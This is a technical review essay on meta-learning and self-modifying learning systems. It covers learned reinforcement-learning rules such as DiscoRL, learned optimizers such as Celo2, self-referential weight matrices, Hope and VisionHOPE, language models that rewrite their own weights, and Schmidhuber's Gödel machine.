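MAML changes a system's weights but not the gradient descent rule that updates them. Resetting the weights to their starting point before each task erases what the system learned on the previous one.

Other meta-learners learn an explicit update rule. Ren and colleagues trace this approach to 1991, when Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave a network's learning rule its own adjustable parameters. In 2016, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used a recurrent network, which carries a state from one step to the next, as the optimizer for another network. In these systems, the outer loop changes the learning rule, and the change lasts because every later task uses the same parameters φ until someone retrains them.

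A recurrent network can also learn a task without changing any weights, by using its activations, the temporary values it computes while running. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* describes a network that uncovers hidden tiles on a board. At each move the network receives the board, its previous action and the reward for that action, so its state can store what earlier moves revealed. Reinforcement learning on many boards trained the weights that let it do this. Similarly, a network with fixed weights that receives the pair (1, 2) could store the ratio 2 in its state and output 6 when the next input is 3.

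In-context learning, in which a language model picks up a pattern from its prompt, works in the same way. The pretraining loss includes text late in a document, which a network predicts better if it can use patterns from earlier in the document. Pretraining therefore acts as an outer loop, even if nobody designed it as one. The ability to pick up patterns is stored in the weights, so it persists across prompts.

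| What the outer loop learns | Part it changes | What changes during a new task | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (MAML) | Weights | Weights, by ordinary gradient descent | The starting point |
| Explicit update rule | Learning rule | Weights, by the learned rule | The rule |
| Procedure in activations | Weights | Activations only | The weights that carry out the procedure |

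SEAL is a meta-learner too, since its outer loop trains the model to write better data for the inner loop. In a network that learns through its activations, the weights serve as a learning rule, so the label again depends on which loop one is describing.

### A reinforcement-learning rule that people did not write

In reinforcement learning, the learning rule must turn rewards into targets. DQN, a standard rule designed by people, trains an estimate of future reward toward the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation. This is a form of temporal-difference learning. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) searched automatically over loss functions and rediscovered temporal-difference learning from scratch. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) learned an entire update rule on toy environments,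 and the rule also worked to some extent on Atari video games.

The successor to that rule, DiscoRL, competes with the best rules that people have designed. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a page accompanying their paper in *Nature*, describes how they discovered it. Each agent outputs probabilities for its possible actions and a set of predictions, some of which have no meaning fixed in advance. A separate neural network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs target action probabilities and predictions. An ordinary optimizer then adjusts the agent's weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets.

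The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Many agents learn from it at once, each in its own environment. The program measures how much reward they earn and works back through their updates to calculate how a change in the meta-network would have affected that reward. Over many rounds, the free predictions become useful. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions carry information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the agent's future actions will be.

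Oh and colleagues describe the meta-network as defining the agent's loss function, so DiscoRL changes the inner objective along with the learning rule. The outer objective, earning more reward in the environments people chose, stays fixed.

They trained one version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of environments it had not trained on. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103, and tested both versions on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle). They report that DiscoRL outperformed or was competitive with the state of the art across the benchmarks. It also worked for agents much larger than those used in discovery. It can transfer so widely partly because the meta-network doesn't take in the screen image, so a new game can have different graphics and controls.

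Smaller tests by other researchers give a less favourable picture. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, trained five new agents per game with Disco103 and five with DQN. He also tested GREMLIN, a rule he had discovered himself with DiscoRL's method. Higher scores are better:

| Game | Disco103 | DQN | GREMLIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 | −227 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 | 47 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
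| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 | 178 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 | 282 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 | 189 |

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six games, which shows that the discovered rule isn't better than an old hand-designed one under all conditions. The comparison doesn't refute the published results, because these agents were small, played for 4 million decisions instead of the 200 million environment steps in the published Atari evaluation, and received the Atari console's memory instead of its screen.

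Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, also found mixed results. When Luo reversed the controls partway through Catch, a simple ball-catching game, agents using Disco103 seemed to recover much better than agents using DQN, but the advantage disappeared when both methods could store the same amount of past experience. Luo also studied an internal state that Disco103 carries from one update to the next. With this state, agents learned Catch when rewards were multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 1,000, but when Luo reset it to zero after each update, they succeeded only from 1 to 1,000. So part of the learning procedure adapts during an agent's lifetime, although the meta-network's weights do not change.

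People still chose the environments and rewards, the agents' architecture, the inputs and outputs of the meta-network, the length of an agent's life and the optimizer that applies the targets. They also decided when to stop discovery and freeze the rule. The discovery program as a whole changes its learning rule, but an agent trained with the frozen rule changes only its own weights, so what it learns doesn't improve the rule for the next agent.

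Gaspard tried to train his own rule without human-designed games, using 16 games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks. The trained rule beat its untrained version on all 26 games he tested, including the six in the table, but DQN still scored higher on most of them. Human choices also still shaped the training, because Gaspard had to design the family of random games and kept only those on which a variant of DQN learned to beat simple fixed strategies.

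Researchers sometimes deliberately keep parts of the learning system fixed. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in which language models write update rules as code. Every rule trains the same network with the same optimizer, so that differences in performance come from the rule.

### Learned optimizers against hand-designed ones

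DiscoRL sets an agent's targets and leaves an ordinary optimizer to turn errors into weight changes. A learned optimizer replaces the ordinary one, but it must compete with strong hand-designed optimizers. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, scales each weight's step using a running record of that weight's gradients. Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, orthogonalizes the update to a whole matrix of weights, which strengthens directions that would otherwise change little. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites evidence that Muon trains models with billions of weights at roughly twice AdamW's compute efficiency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon.

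For several years the leading learned optimizer was VeLO, from 2022. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that training VeLO took 4,000 months of processor time, about ten times the compute used for GPT-3, and that VeLO failed on models with more than 600 million weights. The paper's own optimizer, also called Celo2, took 4.5 hours to train on a graphics processor. It applies the same network, with two layers of eight units, to every weight in a matrix. The network's inputs include the weight, its gradient and several running averages of past gradients, and its output is a proposed change to the weight. Celo2 then orthogonalizes the proposed changes, as Muon does, and rescales them.

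Moudgil and colleagues trained Celo2 only on small networks that classify images of 8 by 8 pixels. They then used it to train a language model with 124 million weights. The better of two variants finished with a loss of 3.35588, effectively tied with Muon at 3.35636.

Part of the improvement came from having the outer loop learn less. An earlier version, Celo, also learned a schedule for the step size and failed on large tasks. With Celo2, people tune the step size for each task. Cheong and colleagues had a similar experience with self-edits.

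The strongest result of 2026 comes from a better way of training such optimizers. A learned optimizer tends to fail late in a long run, when its small errors have accumulated, but most outer-loop training repeatedly starts new runs from the beginning. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, save the state at the point of lowest loss in one run and often start the next run there. This makes training unstable, so they begin by having the learned optimizer imitate an expert, a trusted optimizer designed by people:

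applied update = (1 − α) × expert's update + α × learned update

As α rises from 0 to 1 during training, the outer loss shifts from measuring how closely the learned update matches the expert's to measuring how well the network performs its task. The learned optimizer can therefore outperform its expert.

Huang and colleagues also avoid differentiating through long runs, because the resulting gradients can explode or vanish. They estimate the outer gradient by comparing the loss when random noise is added to φ with the loss when the same noise is subtracted. In the toy model, where a is 0.1, raising it to 0.15 gives a loss of 1.445 and lowering it to 0.05 gives a loss of 1.805. Subtracting the second loss from the first and dividing by 0.1, the gap between the two values of a, gives −3.6, the same gradient as before.

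The improved Celo2 trained for less than seven hours on one processor. It reached a lower loss than carefully tuned versions of AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights. On a model with 1.3 billion weights, however, Muon had the lowest loss. A learned rule can therefore beat the best hand-designed one, but so far only on models far smaller than those where savings would matter most. Celo2 also owes much to Muon, which it imitated early in training and whose orthogonalization step it keeps.

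Results against weaker baselines are less informative. In *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History*, Choi, Maulana and Jung (2026) trained an optimizer in under an hour. It beat Adam, the method on which AdamW is based, on small language, image and graph models. But they left Adam at its default settings, so tuning it might have closed some of the gap.

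### Does the outer loop need a loop of its own?

Huang and colleagues trained their learned optimizer with AdamW, a fixed optimizer designed by people. AdamW has its own step size, and a bad value can ruin the outer loop. In the toy model, an outer step size of 0.1 worked well when (1, 2) was the only task. If we add (3, 6), the outer gradient at a = 0.1 becomes −36, and one outer step raises a to 3.7. An inner step on (3, 6) then takes w to 66.6.

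A third loop could learn the outer step size, but it would need its own update rule. However many loops a designer adds, the top one follows a rule that no loop changes. One proposed solution is to replace the stack of loops with a single network that changes all its own weights, including those that produce the changes.

The toy model also suggests why few people build a third loop. With (1, 2) as the only task, the best outer step size is 0.25, which takes a from 0.1 to 1 in one outer step. With the original outer step size of 0.1, a comes within 0.01 of 1 in nine steps. The third loop would save eight steps and leave the system with practically the same learning rule. In harder problems, a better outer optimizer might find a better rule and find it faster, so the benefit won't always be this small.

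Each added loop increases the computation needed, because testing one setting of the third loop can require a complete run of the second. At seven hours per run, a thousand tests for Huang and colleagues' optimizer would take 7,000 hours. Gaspard reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 processor cores, so a thousand repetitions would take about 123 million core-hours. Estimating results from partial runs would reduce these figures but favour settings that help early on.

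In practice, people act as the third loop, and they try few settings. Huang and colleagues, for example, tried three learning rates for AdamW. People also choose the outer method largely by judgement. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a severe lack of comparisons between the available methods. Moudgil and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Luke Metz and colleagues on using learned optimizers to train themselves. This removes the separate outer optimizer, but people still have to choose the tasks and the measure of success.

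Improving the process that produces a learning rule can bring large gains. From VeLO to Celo2, the compute used for training fell from thousands of processor-months to a few hours, and the resulting optimizer worked on larger models. But researchers achieved this by redesigning the optimizer's network, normalizing its output, and no longer letting it set the step size. A third loop that only tuned numbers could not have made those changes, just as an outer loop that adjusts only *a* can't introduce division by the square of the input.

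The fixed top level doesn't seem to be holding these systems back at present. Oh and colleagues made DiscoRL stronger by adding more numerous and varied environments, and Huang and colleagues improved Celo2 by training it on the later stages of long runs, both without needing another loop.

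## Can one network rewrite both its weights and the way it rewrites them?

In 1993, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed replacing the whole stack of learning loops with a single network. The idea grew out of his earlier work on fast weights, which uses two networks. A slow network reads the input and outputs changes to the weights of a fast network, which computes the answer. The fast weights change with every input, but the slow weights stay fixed once gradient descent has trained them.

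A third network could program the slow one, and researchers built such a system in 2021. But Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* that this only moves the fixed weights up a level, to the third network.

In Schmidhuber's 1993 design, every weight in a recurrent network has a binary address. Special output units specify an address and a change to the weight stored there, and special input units receive that weight's current value. The network is self-referential because the weights leading to these units have addresses too, so it can alter how it selects and changes weights.

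The design is slow because it changes one weight at a time. A network with 100 units, each connected to all the others and to itself, has 10,000 weights, so revising each of them once takes 10,000 operations. It can't set them all independently in one step because it has only 100 activations. *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2022) shows that any network that updates all its own variables while combining them must use some variables more than once. Irie and colleagues do this with an outer product, which multiplies every number in one short list by every number in another to produce a whole table of weight changes.

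### One update by hand

In the 2022 version, a single matrix W does the work of both the slow and the fast network. At each step, it turns the input x into an output, a key, a query and a learning rate, and then changes itself:

output, key k, query q, learning rate β = W φ(x)

old value = W φ(k)

new value = W φ(q)

next W = W + σ(β) × (new value − old value) ⊗ φ(k)

The function φ turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, σ maps β into the range 0 to 1, and ⊗ is the outer product. The key determines where in the matrix the change goes, and the query determines which stored value to copy.

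This update is a gradient step like the toy model's, which adds step size × (target − prediction) × input to w. Here the key is the input, the old value is the prediction and the new value is the target. At every step, the matrix generates its own training example and step size, and the update trains the matrix on that example.

The smallest useful case has two inputs and one output. Its matrix has two columns and six rows: one for the output, two each for the key and the query, and one for the learning rate. We can leave out φ to keep the arithmetic short.

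| Rows | Column 1 before | Column 2 | Column 1 after one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Key | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Query | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Learning rate β | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

The input (1, 0) selects column 1, which contains the output 2, the key (1, 0), the query (0, 1) and β = 0. Applying σ to β gives a step size of 0.5. The key retrieves column 1 as the old value, and the query retrieves column 2 as the new one. The update therefore moves column 1 halfway to column 2. Column 2 stays the same because the second entry of the key is 0.

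If the same input arrives again, the output is 4, and β is now 1.1, which gives a step size of 0.75. The second update raises the stored output to 5.5, whereas the original step size of 0.5 would have raised it only to 5. The first update therefore changed both the matrix's output and the step size of its next update. If the two columns had held different keys or queries, the update would also have changed where the matrix writes or what it copies.

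The matrix itself produced the target of 6, and the update contains no measure of error. The network can learn from the outside world only if its input contains feedback, so Irie and colleagues feed it the correct labels along with the images.

### What stays outside the matrix

The matrix replaces the middle levels of the stack but not the outer loop. Gradient descent still trains the initial matrix (the twelve starting numbers in the example) on an objective that people choose.

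The form of the update is fixed too, which limits what the matrix can become. Each new column is a mixture of old columns, so if all the output weights start at zero, they stay at zero whatever the input. The architecture is also fixed, since an update can't add a row or a column. The matrix changes its weights, and through them its training examples (the data level) and its step size (the learning-rule level).

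These changes last only one episode in Irie and colleagues' game experiments. The matrix returns to its initial values when the episode ends, and only the outer loop changes those values. Within an episode, one update affects the next, but the following episode begins with the original learning rule.

The network also has no test for accepting or rejecting individual updates while it is running. The outer loop only favours initial matrices whose updates turned out well in training. Irie and colleagues warn that there is no guarantee the self-modifications will, in the long run, preserve the objective that gradient descent trained the matrix for.

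### The experiments of 2022

Irie and colleagues compared their matrix with DeltaNet, a fast-weight network that uses the same kind of update but has fixed slow weights, which program the fast ones. The comparison helps isolate the effect of letting the slow weights change too. The image tests used handwritten characters from Omniglot and photographs from Mini-ImageNet. In each test, the network saw one or five labelled examples of each of five classes and then had to classify a new image.

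| Test | DeltaNet | Self-referential matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, one example per class | 97.2% | 97.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet, one example per class | 47.0% | 47.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, five examples per class | 62.7% | 61.4% |
| Mini-ImageNet after a sudden switch from Omniglot | 50.4% | 53.3% |
| Six ProcGen games, score on new levels | 18.6 | 20.0 |

Self-reference made little difference when the kind of task stayed the same. MAML, which learns only a starting point for gradient descent, did slightly better than the self-referential matrix on Mini-ImageNet, with accuracies of 48.7% (one-shot) and 63.1% (five-shot). The matrix had an advantage when the images switched from characters to photographs partway through a sequence, where one would expect a changeable learning rule to help.

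One agent learned all six games over 300 million steps. A version of the matrix without self-modification scored 15.3 on new levels, so changing weights during play clearly helped. The further gain over DeltaNet is less certain, because the scores had standard deviations of 1.7 to 1.8 points across training runs and sets of levels. The benefit also depended on keeping the changes for a whole episode. When Irie and colleagues reset the matrix every 50 steps, the score fell to 16.1.

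The learning rates that the matrix produced during the games could have ranged from 0 to 1 but stayed between 0.50 and 0.65. This part of the learning rule therefore hardly changed, though the keys and queries may have varied more.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The game-playing networks had about a million weights, and networks without any self-modification could solve most of the tasks. Irie and colleagues left it to later work to design tests that directly measure self-improvement.

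### Replacing the outer optimizer with selection

Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that self-reference adds nothing to what a network can represent as long as gradient descent sets its starting weights. A sufficiently large recurrent network with fixed weights could store a self-referential network's weights in its activations and simulate every update, though one design may be easier to train than the other. They consider self-reference necessary only when there is no outer optimizer, because any weight the network can't change would then keep its random starting value.

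Their alternative to an outer optimizer is fitness monotonic execution. It starts with a randomly initialized self-referential network, using nearly the same update as Irie and colleagues, and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a version of the network from a stored collection, favouring versions with a higher average reward.
2. Run it in the environment for a fixed number of steps, during which it modifies itself.
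3. Add the modified version to the collection.

No gradient or outside procedure determines how the weights change. To limit storage, the program sorts recent versions into groups by performance and samples the better groups exponentially more often.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber first tested this on a choice between two slot-machine arms, where one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, the network always chose the rewarded arm. Hill climbing, which adds random noise to the weights and keeps the best result, worked equally well. Selection alone can therefore solve this problem, so the test doesn't show that self-modification is any better than noise.

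In the second test, Cartpole, the network has to balance a pole on a moving cart. The self-modifying network learned to balance the pole for about 100 steps. It improved faster than hill climbing, even though Kirsch and Schmidhuber had tuned the amount of noise used in hill climbing. They suggest that selection favoured good ways of self-modifying as well as good behaviour. Their evidence is the faster progress over five runs; they did not measure the quality of the modifications separately.

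A third test swapped the two arms at random intervals. Networks that received the reward as an input learned to switch arms, while those without it failed to adapt.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber concede that fitness monotonic execution may be a minimal meta-optimizer. But they argue that optimizers usually specify how a solution changes, whereas here the network generates the changes. In Koch's terms, they have moved the mechanism into the network and left the criterion outside. People still choose the reward, the length of each run and the rule that gives better versions more time, and without that rule nothing would favour useful changes over harmful ones. It seems fair to call the method a meta-optimizer, though it leaves far more to the network than gradient descent does.

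### Hope, a self-modifying language model

Behrouz and colleagues applied self-reference to language models in 2025 with Hope, which puts their Nested Learning ideas into practice. Hope extends Titans, an earlier model that stores text in a small neural network by training that network as it reads. Such models usually compute the keys, values and learning rates for this training with fixed matrices. Hope computes them with small networks, and another network sets the retention rate, which is the share of the old memory that survives each update. All of these networks also change during reading, and each generates its own training targets, as in the 2022 matrix.

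Updating the learning rule after every token would slow training, because the model would have to process text one token at a time. Hope instead divides the text into chunks and computes all the keys, values and rates for a chunk from the networks as they stood at its start. This allows parallel training, which the 2022 matrix does not, but the learning rule reflects new text only once per chunk.

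The self-modifying part feeds into a "continuum memory system", a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. The corresponding blocks in a Transformer, the standard architecture for language models, don't change after training. Gradient descent still sets the initial values of the self-modifying part and the memory blocks.

Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope from scratch at two sizes, 760 million weights on 30 billion tokens and 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. These are average accuracies on language and common-sense reasoning tests:

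| Model | 760 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer++ (an improved Transformer) | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| RWKV-7 (a recurrent model) | 50.6% | 55.3% |
| Titans | 51.7% | 56.8% |
| Hope | 52.3% | 58.0% |

Hope had the highest average at both sizes, but the larger version has less than a two-hundredth of the weights of DeepSeek v4 Flash, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the design would perform at the scale of current models. Transformers are also still better at recalling exact details from a text. On one recall test, FDA, the Transformer scored 67.3% and Hope 41.9%. In a harder search through 16,000 tokens containing several keys, the scores were 61.4% and 14.8%. A Transformer keeps a record of every token in its context, whereas Hope must compress the text into a limited number of weights.

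To measure what self-modification contributes, Behrouz and colleagues fixed or removed one part of the model at a time. Average accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.1% when the network that computes values stayed fixed during reading, to 56.9% when the one that computes keys stayed fixed, and to 57.3% without the continuum memory system. The self-modifying parts therefore help at this scale. It is unclear whether the queries adapt too, because Behrouz and colleagues describe the query matrix as the only one that doesn't, yet their list of changes to the full model includes fixing it.

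Hope's results on continual learning, where a model has to learn new material without losing the old, come from a different version. Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights, giving them blocks that update at different speeds but keeping ordinary attention in place of the self-modifying part. In one test, a model learned two unfamiliar languages in succession from its context. The unconverted model translated much worse than when it learned each language separately. A converted model with three extra memory levels almost matched the unconverted model's performance on separate languages. This supports using several update speeds, but it isn't evidence for self-reference. Behrouz and colleagues add that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general.

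A follow-up, *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), also uses blocks that change at different speeds. It adds an offline phase that transfers knowledge from fast-changing blocks to newly activated weights in slower ones. The model then trains on data it has generated itself, much as SEAL does. The aim is to make changes last beyond the current context, unlike those made by the 2022 matrix or the self-modifying part of Hope.

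### Why a self-set learning rate needs a limit

The successor closest to the original idea is the image model in *VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It has five memories that all change as it scans an image. One stores content, and the other four produce the keys, values, learning rates and retention rates. Without an effective cap on the learning rate, the computation diverged early in training.

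A version with single numbers in place of matrices shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate and α the retention rate, each memory M changes as follows:

next M = M × (α − ηk(2k − v))

If α is 0.9, η and k are 1, and v is −1, each update multiplies every memory by 0.9 − 3 = −2.1, more than doubling its size. The same memories produce the next key, value and rates, so this growth can cause more growth. In the toy model, too large a step size also made w diverge, but the step size stayed the same, whereas here the divergence can change it.

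Peng and colleagues keep the learning rate below (1 − α) divided by the distance between key and value. In the example, this limit is 0.1/2 = 0.05. An update at that learning rate shrinks each memory, multiplying it by 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. They add a second limit, which rarely takes effect, and prove that under both limits no memory can grow from one update to the next. The network still sets its own learning rate, but only within limits given by a formula it can't change.

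They also measured how much the changing learning rule helped. A model with 22 million weights correctly classified 82.3% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When only the content memory could change while the model processed an image, accuracy was 81.7%. The gain is about 300 of the 50,000 images, which is small, like most of the gains in Irie and colleagues' comparison with DeltaNet. All five memories return to their learned starting values before the next image.

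### Editing weights by writing code

The networks from Irie's matrix to VisionHOPE change themselves through a fixed formula. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a language model inspect its weights and write code that changes them, but block it from using gradients and optimizers. This gives the model much more freedom in how it changes itself. The method is also a better candidate for what Koch calls reflexive change, because the model can measure its own internal activity and use the results to choose an edit.

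The main experiment used Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice math problems. It could run code up to 200 times and make up to 20 test runs, for example to compare its answers with and without an edit. The program then tested the finished edit on reserved problems, and the model decided whether to submit the edit.

The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. The unedited model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of tokens, in one case writing the same sentence 549 times, and the edit made this rarer. A smaller model in the same family, with 2 billion weights, made no edit, and another, with 9 billion, submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

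Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. *Self-WSP* (2026) reports successful self-editing by a Qwen3.5 model with only 0.8 billion weights, which casts doubt on any fixed size threshold. However, that result is for the edited model that gained most on validation questions, so the difference may come from how each experiment searched for and selected edits.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, the weights of the model doing the editing never change during a session, and every session starts from the original weights. The model therefore rewrites its weights without changing how it will make the next edit. The three submitted edits didn't build on one another, and three independent results would be in rising order one time in six by chance. Chance could therefore explain why accuracy rose and never fell over the eight sessions, a pattern Fan and colleagues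 emphasize. Testing whether an edit can improve the editor would require using the edited model to run the next session.

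## Can every part of a system be open to change, including the part that approves changes?

In the systems described so far, the acceptance test, or the reward behind it, lies outside the part that changes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program that can rewrite any of its own code, including the code that accepts or rejects rewrites, but must first prove that the rewrite will be useful. The program is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed in 1931 how statements in a formal system can refer to themselves.

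### A program that proves things about itself

The initial software has two parts. A problem solver interacts with the environment and collects rewards. It can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for useful rewrites of the whole program, including the proof searcher itself.

Proofs start from axioms, which the searcher may use without proving them. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, the environment as far as the designers know it, the rewards and the costs of computing. They also include the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability, and a utility function that defines the machine's goal. For example, one hardware axiom specifies how the pointer to the next instruction advances, and a reward axiom might specify that total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.

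Schmidhuber points out that a program can contain a complete description of itself, because it can include a routine that prints the program's own text. This avoids an endless series of descriptions, each containing another.

The searcher can also turn observations into theorems, so its proofs can use experience. If it reads bits 6 to 9 of memory and finds 1001, it may add the statement that those bits held 1001 at that time. Some parts of memory change during reading, so the searcher first checks whether it can read them reliably.

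A self-rewrite then happens in four steps:

1. The searcher runs a proof technique, a program that writes a proof line by line. Its instructions let it add only axioms, observations and statements that follow from earlier lines.
2. The proof technique also writes a candidate rewrite, itself a program, into an area of memory called *switchprog*.
3. A subroutine called *check* examines whether the last line of the proof is a target theorem, which states that running *switchprog* at a particular time t₁ is better than not running it.
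4. If so, and if enough time remains before t₁, *check* changes a bit called *switchbit* from 0 to 1, waits until t₁ and hands control to *switchprog*.

In symbols, the target theorem is:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

Here, s is the state of the machine, Env is the state of the environment, and ⊕ means that we replace the actual value of *switchbit* with the stated one. The utility u is typically the machine's expected reward from t₁ until the end of its life. If *switchbit* stays at 0, the old program keeps running and searching. The theorem therefore means that switching now has a higher expected utility than continuing to search.

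This is the clearest example so far of what Koch calls reflexive change. Some premises of the proof come from the machine's description of its own code, and the rewrite doesn't happen without the proof.

### What "continuing to search" includes

Suppose a machine has 100 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per step. Its proof searcher finds rewrite A, which deletes the searcher and uses the freed computing time to earn 2 units per step. Installing any rewrite takes 10 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. Switching to A now yields 90 × 2 = 180 units, whereas never switching yields 100. A test that compared A only with the present problem solver would accept it.

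The target theorem compares A with everything the present program would do if it continued, including later rewrites. If the searcher would find a better rewrite, B, after 20 more steps, and B earns 3 units per step, continuing yields 20 + (70 × 3) = 230, so the target theorem for A is false. If the searcher would need 60 more steps to find B, continuing yields 60 + (30 × 3) = 150, and the theorem is true.

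Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalizes this reasoning. It states that whenever the machine changes itself after proving a target theorem, the change has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The machine can only run the current *switchprog* or keep searching, and the option to keep searching covers every candidate the searcher might find later. If one of those candidates were worth waiting for, a machine with consistent axioms couldn't prove the target theorem for the current *switchprog*.

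"Globally optimal" here means only that installing a rewrite now is better than waiting for what this particular searcher would find later, so even a mediocre rewrite can qualify if the searcher is slow enough. If B is 60 steps away, the machine installs A and earns 180 units, although installing B at once would have earned 270.

The machine can sometimes use a general limit to prove something about a search it hasn't carried out. Suppose the axioms imply that no program can earn more than 2 units per step. If the machine searches for n more steps before switching, it earns at most n + 2 × (90 − n) = 180 − n, which is less than the 180 it gets from A. It can therefore prove the target theorem for A without working out what else the searcher would find. Without such a limit, it would have to predict its own search, and there may be no quicker way to do that than to run it.

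The theorem's other assumption is that the axioms are consistent, but the argument needs them to be true of the machine's actual environment, and consistent axioms can be false. In the toy model, one training step with step size a on an input x multiplies the error in w by 1 − ax². If one axiom is that every input lies between −1 and 1, a short proof shows that a step size of 0.4 reduces the error at least as fast as 0.1 on every possible task. But if an input of 3 then arrives, the multiplier is 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −2.6, and w diverges just as it did when a program had tested the new step size on a single task. The proof was valid, but the axiom was false, and no proof from the axioms can guarantee that they are true of the environment.

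### How the meta-levels collapse into one

A stack of learning loops always has a top loop that nothing improves. The Gödel machine has no separate loop for each level, because its utility function counts all reward until the end of its life, including reward earned after later rewrites. Suppose a rewrite makes the searcher better at finding rewrites but slows down the problem solver. To prove the target theorem, the machine has to show that the gains from all the later changes outweigh the immediate loss. Schmidhuber says that all the meta-levels collapse into one, because a proof that a rewrite is useful covers its effects on all later self-modifications.

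This also answers the worry that a useful first rewrite might remove the safeguards against harmful later ones. If the later rewrites would lower expected utility by more than the first one raises it, the target theorem for the first is false.

However, the collapse makes each proof harder to find because it has to cover more. The machine also uses its current axioms, utility function and *check* routine to evaluate proposed replacements for them, so these stay fixed during each decision. It can change all of them over its lifetime, but each change has to pass the test in force at the time.

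### What the machine may rewrite

Schmidhuber lists several kinds of possible rewrite, which fit the five levels only loosely because a Gödel machine is a program and need not have weights. But its proof searcher determines how the code changes, so it serves as a learning rule.

| What changes | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing | The proof searcher gets a different share of the computing time | Learning rule |
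| Problem solver | It starts running experiments to learn about its environment | Training data; other rewrites of the solver could change its weights, learning rule or architecture |
| Axioms | Theorems already proved become axioms, which shortens later proofs | Learning rule |
| Proof searcher | A subroutine becomes faster, or the searcher tries proofs in a different order | Learning rule |
| Utility function and target theorem | New versions replace the old ones if they are provably better by the old ones | Objective |
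| Hardware | The machine spends 10 of its 100 years building a faster computer | None of the five |

The machine may even delete its proof searcher. Schmidhuber describes environments in which the best strategy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, so any time spent on proofs is wasted. In such an environment, a Gödel machine could prove that it should remove the searcher, and it would then have no way to approve further rewrites.

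The program can't change the rule by which the hardware moves from one state to the next, and *switchprog* can't overwrite the clock or the memory that holds inputs from the environment. If rewards arrive as inputs, the program therefore can't write itself a reward directly. The faster computer in the table is consistent with these limits because the machine builds it from materials in its environment, while the original processor continues to follow its old rule. "Every part" therefore means every part of the software. If the system includes the whole computer, some of it is permanently fixed.

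### When a useful rewrite has no affordable proof

Gödel proved that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, cannot prove some true statements. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some useful rewrites, however much computing time it has. Schmidhuber accepts this and adds that one can construct environments and utility functions in which the machine never proves any target theorem.

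He replies that such cases need not be typical. The machine only has to show that switching has higher utility than the alternative, without calculating what that utility is, and limited rewrites should often be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, a machine controls an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. The machine can't work out the best plan for the evening in time, but it may be able to prove that the agent should set off for the supermarket now and leave the details of the route for later.

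Schmidhuber also argues that if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, "humans cannot do much either". This seems hasty, because the researchers who adopted the Muon optimizer relied on experiments, not on a proof that it would train their next model better. The Gödel machine can use experimental evidence too, because the target theorem concerns expected reward. It could use its observations and a prior probability distribution over possible environments to prove that making a rewrite has higher expected utility than not making it, even if the rewrite might fail. But the designers have to write suitable assumptions into the axioms. If they assume only that some computer program generates the environment, useful consequences may be very hard to derive. Narrower assumptions allow shorter proofs but are more likely to be false.

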